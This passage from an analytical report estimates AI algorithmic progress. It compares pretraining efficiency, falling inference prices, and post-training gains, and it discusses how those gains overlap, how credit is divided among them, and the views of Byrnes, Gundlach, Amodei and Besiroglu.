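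In the current version, Gundlach and colleagues reply that better ways of scaling mixtures of experts may well depend on scale but fall outside the study period, which ends in 2023. They also acknowledge that they tested only some of the important techniques. The study measures pretraining loss, so it doesn't cover instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or reasoning.

Training data could be the most important omission. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although the creators of one new dataset claim a factor of 10. Ho thinks data explains much more. At his rate of tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the differences in design don't seem nearly large enough to explain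 that. Developers now filter their text heavily, add synthetic text and spend billions of dollars on data.

Ho also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can. He doubts that either explanation is enough on its own, since some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

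### The falling price of inference

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and different colleagues, estimates how fast the price of running a model at a given benchmark score falls. For frontier models, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Part of this fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which any company can offer. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year for better algorithms.

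Prices per token have often fallen faster, by factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year for three levels of capability in one set of Epoch AI figures. But newer models reach their scores partly by producing more text. If the price per token falls 20-fold while answers become eight times longer, the price per task falls only 2.5-fold.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train, and performs better when it reasons at length. It costs about as much per token but uses many more tokens, so it is more expensive to run on the same tests. An estimate based on training compute shows a large gain, while one based on the price per task would show a loss unless it adjusted for the higher score.

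The three kinds of estimate therefore capture different gains from outside pretraining:

| Kind of gain | Loss against training compute | Benchmark scores against training compute | Price per task at a given score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving and compression | No | No | Yes |
| Distillation | Rarely | Yes, unless excluded; teacher's compute not counted | Yes |
| Prompts, sampling and tools | No | Only if the test uses them, as with long reasoning | Yes, minus the cost of extra tokens |
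| Instruction tuning, RLHF and RLVR | No | Yes, with most of their compute not counted | Yes, with training costs counted only if prices cover them |

Even the last column doesn't show how much cheaper an existing model has become, because price estimates track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is usually a new one.

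## Do the gains multiply, and how far do they change the estimate of overall progress?

The gains only partly multiply. Multiplying one set of published estimates for prompting, tools, scaffolds, sampling and fine-tuning would imply an improvement to GPT-3 equivalent to increasing its pretraining compute nearly a billionfold. Assumptions that allow for overlap give a factor of roughly 5 to 120 on tasks that suit the techniques. Separately, GPT-3 could have become perhaps 3 to 32 times cheaper to run per token. A tenfold gain in capability over the 4.3 years between GPT-3 and OpenAI's first reasoning model comes to about 1.7-fold a year. Combined with the usual estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, that would make overall progress about fivefold a year.

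### Overlapping gains

Two techniques overlap when they remove the same waste. For GPT-3 with full contexts, filling the batch cuts the memory read per token about 17-fold, and 4-bit weights cut it 3.7-fold for a single user. Together they cut it 32-fold, less than the roughly 60-fold expected if the gains multiplied, because batching leaves less weight reading per token for 4-bit storage to reduce.

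Gains in capability overlap too. A calculator made GPT-J much better at simple maths, but added less than two points to PaLM's score when PaLM was already writing out its reasoning.

Other techniques help with different tasks, so their gains don't overlap, but multiplying them is still wrong. Suppose one technique gives a tenfold gain only in maths and another gives a tenfold gain only in translation. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 100, but no task gains more than a factor of 10.

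Some gains can't be meaningfully multiplied because they are savings in different resources. Verification saves a factor of 26 in training compute, while 4-bit weights save a factor of 3.7 in memory reads per token.

### A forecast built on judgements of overlap

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to add up the gains while allowing for overlap, as part of risk assessment work at SaferAI. If a model's weights are released or stolen, other people can keep adding techniques to it, so its capabilities may grow for years.

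They started from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, added some techniques, and adjusted the gains to suit an "average task". Within each category, they multiplied the running total by each new technique's gain, raised to a power they call its composability. A gain counts in full at a power of 1 and adds nothing at 0. For example, they estimated a gain of 26 from including solved examples in the prompt and a gain of 3 from chain of thought, which they gave a composability of 0.5. The total gain from prompting is then 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

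| Category | Combined gain by October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Data for fine-tuning | 169 |
| Choosing among solutions | 161 |
| Prompting | 45 |
| Scaffolding | 44 |
| Tools | 16 |

To combine the categories, they sort the gains from largest to smallest and discount each one more heavily than the last:

total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

With their preferred M of 0.6, this is 169 × 21 × 3.9 × 2.3 × 1.4, or about 45,000. The result depends heavily on M, which they chose by judgement. The totals in the table are calculated from their formula, and the growth rates are their own estimates.

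| M | Total gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 4-fold |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 6-fold |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 40-fold |
| 1 (plain multiplication) | 860 million | not given |

There is little evidence for choosing between these values. The best evidence comes from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several documents. For GPT-3.5, using ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions, was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 4, and using the tree-search agent LATS by about 400. Using both was equivalent to a factor of about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the two. Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. But they converted points into compute at 15 points per tenfold increase, and the combined gain of 49 points requires extending that rate over more than three orders of magnitude.

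A total of 45,000 is hard to believe. It would make GPT-3 with the techniques of 2023 equal to a plain model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 700 times the compute that Lifland and colleagues assume for GPT-4. They also point out that no enhancement could realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. Their table also seems to be missing a step. The total for fine-tuning data jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique with a composability of 0, which should have left it unchanged. The steps shown give only 38 for that category and about 19,000 overall.

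Lifland and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and full of guesses, and mainly conclude that somebody should run the experiments. They also recommend forecasting raw performance instead of CEGs, because CEGs become hard to interpret over long periods. Their method is still useful because it shows how much the estimate of overall progress depends on overlap between the gains, which researchers have hardly measured.

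### Two totals for GPT-3

The estimates below cover cost and capability separately. They combine results from earlier sections and are rough, since nobody has measured either total on GPT-3.

| Total | Case | Assumptions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per token | Low | The operator already batches continuously and wastes little memory. Paging adds a factor of 1.7 and 4-bit weights 1.9. | about 3 |
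| Cost per token | High | The operator starts with one request at a time and 16-bit weights, then fills the batch and uses 4-bit weights. | about 32 |
| Capability | Low | The techniques overlap completely, so only one counts, at the bottom of the typical range of 5 to 30. | 5 |
| Capability | High | One technique at the top of that range counts in full. Reasoning training, worth 10 on newer models, counts with a power of 0.6. | about 120 |

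For cost, multiplying the gains is reasonable in the low case because the factor of 1.9 already assumes a full batch. The true figure could be nearer 2 for short requests, where paging helped OPT-175B less. The high case assumes full contexts, but with contexts of 500 tokens the same calculation gives a saving of about 130-fold, close to the limit of 156 set by the GPU's arithmetic units. These figures count only memory reads, so real savings would be smaller. They also exclude any savings from cheaper hardware.

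The size of the savings depends more on the starting point than on the techniques. A company selling access to GPT-3 is unlikely to have served one customer at a time, so the low case is the better estimate of OpenAI's savings. It also matches the threefold price cut of September 2022, though prices depend on more than efficiency.

In the high case for capability, 30 × 10^0.6 gives about 120. The factor of 10 comes from much stronger models, so GPT-3 might gain less. Both capability cases apply to tasks with several steps or checkable answers. There may be no gain in translation, where InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3.

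For users who want both gains, one may offset the other. If a method uses 100 times as many tokens per answer, each answer costs about three times as much as before, even if each token is 32 times cheaper.

### From a one-time gain to a yearly rate

The published rates of algorithmic progress are yearly, so comparing a one-time gain with them means spreading it over a period:

yearly factor = gain^(1 / years)

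OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, 4.3 years later, in September 2024. A tenfold gain over that time is about 1.7-fold a year (10^(1/4.3)). Multiplying this by the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining gives about 5.1-fold a year.

The choice of period changes the answer as much as the size of the gain does. The table shows the combined yearly rate, starting from 3:

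| One-time gain | Spread over 2 years | Over 4.3 years | Over 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 120 | 33 | 9.1 | 4.6 |

Spreading the gain over two years makes sense if nearly all of it arrived between late 2022 and o1. Spreading it over eleven years matches the period used for the threefold rate, 2012 to 2023, but for most of that time language models had little post-training to improve. The arithmetic is sound either way, but extending the two-year rate into the future assumes that new techniques will keep arriving as fast as they did in those two years.

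The threefold rate leaves out post-training, but MIRI's overall estimate of 20 includes some of it. Multiplying 20 by 1.7 to get 34 would therefore count some of the same gains twice.

An estimate that already includes some of the gain needs a correction between 1 (no change) and the full factor of 1.7. If a sixfold rate already reflects half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, the missing factor is the square root of 1.7, or 1.3, and the corrected rate is 7.8. Nobody knows the true share. Counting the post-training compute that these estimates mostly omit would lower the rate.

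### Credit depends on the order of changes

Multiplying 3 by 1.7 assumes that new post-training helps old and new base models equally. An invented example shows what happens if it doesn't. Suppose four combinations of base model and post-training, all using the same pretraining compute, get these scores on a test:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 20 | 45 |
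| New base model | 40 | 50 |

Replacing both the old base model and the old post-training methods with new ones adds 30 points. If the base model is changed first, pretraining gets credit for 20 points and post-training for 10. If post-training is changed first, it gets credit for 25 points and pretraining for 5. The four scores are the same either way, but pretraining's credit drops from 20 points to 5 when the new post-training methods are applied to the old model first.

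Something similar happened when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave old and new base models the same practice on maths problems, and the newer models' lead disappeared. Lifland and colleagues also mention an OpenAI statement that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does.

The gap can also widen. Suppose the old base model scored only 22 with new post-training because it almost never produced a correct answer to learn from. Post-training would then account for 2 points if counted first, and pretraining would account for 28. This may be the case for GPT-3-era models on competitive programming.

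One way to divide the credit is to average each factor's contribution over all possible orders in which the factors could be added, which gives its Shapley value. In the first example, pretraining gets 12.5 points and post-training gets 17.5. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used this method to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. Averaging is a fair convention, but the result doesn't describe any model that someone could build.

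The evidence for GPT-3 lacks the most useful score, which is that of the old base model with new post-training. The comparison with gpt-oss-20b covers only the old base model with old post-training and the new base model with new post-training, so it can't separate the contributions of the base model and post-training.

### Byrnes on ceilings

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes doubts that most of these gains belong in an exponential trend. He says he has never trained a language model and wrote the essay quickly, but his argument about optimizations is good. As GPUs get faster and clusters larger, engineers have to work hard just to keep the hardware as busy as before. From outside, a company seems to have more compute and the same efficiency, even though its engineers have made many improvements.

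A commenter on the essay supplied figures that support this. The share of peak arithmetic capacity used in large training runs was 30% in a 2019 project, 46% for PaLM in 2022, 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure on the commenter's list is 55%. (The commenter says Claude wrote most of the comment, with many corrections.) The commenter offered the figures as criticism of an earlier version of the essay, which had allowed up to a 20-fold gain from optimizations. Byrnes revised the essay and now allows that much only over a careless early setup.

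Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studies the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between 2024 and 2026, nearly all the time saved came from using fewer FLOP, while better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The FLOP counts are estimates by AI models. The software was also well optimized at the start, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from better hardware use before 2024.

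Because of the ceiling, an operator running GPT-3 can get the 32-fold saving only once, though it is still available to anyone who runs an old model inefficiently. The cost total is therefore useful for comparing two dates, but converting it into a yearly rate and projecting it forward would be wrong.

### Are RLHF and RLVR efficiency gains?

Byrnes excludes RLHF, RLVR, tools and long reasoning from his efficiency categories, while a commenter counts RLHF and RLVR as measurable compute savings. Each is right about some tasks, because a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is defined only for tasks where more pretraining would also have raised the score. The commenter also said that RLVR had made possible tasks that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Byrnes's view fits those tasks better.

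Byrnes replied that he didn't mean to play down these methods. He was asking whether they could explain two particular claims of exponential progress, and he thought they couldn't. The estimate by Ho and colleagues uses loss on text, which these methods don't improve. The other claim, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seems to be about different techniques. The commenter answered that loss is no longer a good measure because developers now put so much effort into reasoning. That is a fair reason to use another measure for newer models, but the old estimate still doesn't include gains from RLVR.

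They also disagreed about synthetic data. The commenter would count it as an algorithmic gain, because better algorithms produce better data and because RLVR's training problems would be useless without RLVR. As in the two-by-two problem, if two changes work only together, no measurement can show which caused more of the gain.

### Nanochat and the 600-fold fall in cost

These arguments can be checked against nanochat, a small open project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to the level of GPT-2. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that OpenAI's original run in 2019 cost about $43,000, and that in January 2026 nanochat could exceed GPT-2's average on 22 tests for about $73. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

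Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimizations | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, as he intended. Only the hardware figure comes from a separate measurement, a 30% yearly rise in FLOP per dollar. His account could therefore be right, but many other sets of factors would fit equally well. Without the hardware gain, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

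Gundlach analysed a similar case, Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the largest GPT-2 for $672. Gundlach puts the original cost at up to $50,000. He attributes a factor of about 11 of the reduction to hardware and 3 to using fewer FLOP, which leaves 2.25 for better use of the hardware. That is close to Byrnes's 2.5, but the agreement means little because Gundlach warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four. His hardware figure also uses a peak speed for the H100 of 1,979 trillion operations a second, about twice what the chip can do in ordinary 16-bit training. Halving that speed would lower the hardware factor to about 5.5, near Byrnes's 6, and raise the factor left for better use of the hardware to 4.5.

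Byrnes and Gundlach differ more about data. Nanochat trains on selected educational text, while GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, and Byrnes thinks this accounts for much of the gain on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Gundlach notes that OpenAI also trained GPT-2 on the same text many times. Using more text once would have been more efficient, even at the same quality. He guesses that better text alone was worth a factor of 2 to 4.

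Gundlach combines the speedrun with a tenfold gain from better data and better use of it, for a total of about 300-fold from 2019 to 2026, or 2.2-fold a year. That rate is a little below the threefold rate for pretraining and comes from very small models. It also leaves out nearly everything discussed in this report, because both projects compare base models. The cost may keep falling, since METR (2026) mentions further speed-ups to nanochat from automated research.

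### Amodei's compute multipliers

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei called improvements of this kind "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 2, for example, lets a developer reach a given score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers (about 1.2), sometimes medium ones (about 2), and occasionally very large ones (about 10). A 2020 paper from his team had suggested that the combined gain was 1.68-fold a year, and he guessed that the rate had since risen to about fourfold a year.

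Amodei's account has an advantage because he can see unpublished work. A company would need only eight small improvements a year, each multiplying efficiency by 1.2, to reach a gain of about 4.3 times. But the gains would have to multiply fully, and those from the component changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested did not.

Byrnes reads Amodei as claiming at least a 3,000-fold gain in seven years, which he does not find credible. Commenters replied that Amodei gave fourfold a year as the current rate, not the rate for the whole period. Gains of 1.68 times a year for four years and 4 times a year for three would give a total of about 500-fold. Byrnes thinks this reading is too generous, because even three very large multipliers would combine to give 1,000-fold.

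Byrnes suspects that some of the difference is double counting, and gives two examples:

- A company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, communication delays cut this to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. They may record a 1.5-fold gain, although the company has more chips and the same efficiency as before.
- A new chip supports numbers with fewer bits, and engineers adapt the training software to use them. The company may record the saving as an algorithmic gain, while outsiders record it as better hardware.

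Amodei's wording partly supports this suspicion. He says that new hardware shifts the cost curve just as better algorithms do, and that the older figure of 1.68 left hardware out. If the fourfold rate includes hardware that improves by 30% a year, software accounts for a factor of about 3.1 a year, nearly the same as the published rate for pretraining. This is only one reading, and Amodei doesn't give a breakdown.

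He treats reinforcement learning for reasoning separately, as a change in what developers scale up. He wrote that, while this training was at an early stage, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. His fourfold rate therefore seems to exclude reasoning training, so one could add that gain without counting it twice.

### Does distillation explain falling prices?

Adjusted for competition and hardware, the price of running a model at a given level of quality has fallen about threefold a year. Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason. As the largest models improve, developers use them to train better small ones, which reach scores that used to need a large model.

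A commenter objected that distillation can lower the price only once. Small models suddenly improve when developers first use it, but after that, small and large models should improve at the same pace, as Google's Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro presumably do.

Byrnes answered with a hypothetical example. Alice distils an older Claude model into one with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils a newer, stronger one into 40 billion. Both models get the same score because Bob's better teacher makes up for his model's smaller size, but Alice's needs 2.5 times as much computation per token. The computation needed to reach that score keeps falling as long as the teachers keep improving, even if the distillation method never changes. The commenter largely accepted this.

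The example explains how distillation could lower prices year after year, but neither of them measured how much it does. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, cost about a tenth as much to use and did better on almost every benchmark, and that its training didn't involve any larger or more expensive model. That is a company's statement about its own product, and prices include profit margins, but it suggests that prices can fall quickly without a larger teacher.

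If Byrnes is right, progress at the frontier caused part of the fall in inference prices, so adding the two rates would again count that progress twice.

### Algorithms against compute, and the question of cause

Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on the estimate with Ho, said in an online forum that compute for training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms doubled the effect of a given amount of compute about every eight months. He concluded that larger compute budgets were responsible for perhaps two thirds of the gains from 2014 to 2023. Those figures cover only pretraining. He said that naively adding prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, worth a factor of 2 to 50, would make the contributions of compute and algorithms look more equal, though compute's would probably still be larger.

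This is consistent with the rates above. On a logarithmic scale, compute growth of 4.5-fold a year accounts for 58% of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year. Adding a 1.7-fold annual gain from post-training lowers that share to 48%. If the post-training gain is instead a one-time 5-fold or 120-fold improvement spread over 4.3 years, compute's share is 50% or 40%, respectively. "Evenly matched" fairly describes most of this range, though Besiroglu calls the post-training figures somewhat unreliable because they depend on scale.

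Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the same discussion that such percentages measure how much a finished algorithm reduces the compute needed for a result, not whether anyone would have found the algorithm without cheap compute. Researchers need many failed experiments to find a method that works, and others tend to ignore a result shown only at tiny scale. If GPUs had stopped improving in 2011, he argued, progress would have slowed by far more than half. He therefore considered the share usually credited to compute only a loose lower limit on its real influence.

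The history of post-training supports him. Chain of thought made most of the small models in the original tests worse, so a researcher who had only small models would probably have dropped the idea. STaR failed at the outset on GPT-2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would have been a waste of time at GPT-2's size, even if researchers had thought of them then.

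But Amodei says that companies spend more on training when it becomes more efficient, because a better model is worth so much to them. Some of the growth in compute is then a result of better algorithms, so Gwern's lower limit is less secure than he suggests.

Experiments on old models can answer the narrower causal question of what a method does for a particular model. Training GPT-J with STaR showed this for one method, regardless of who invented it or what they needed to do so. Measuring GPT-3's missing score after modern post-training would show how much more capability the old weights could yield, but not whether anyone could have found the methods with the computers of 2020.
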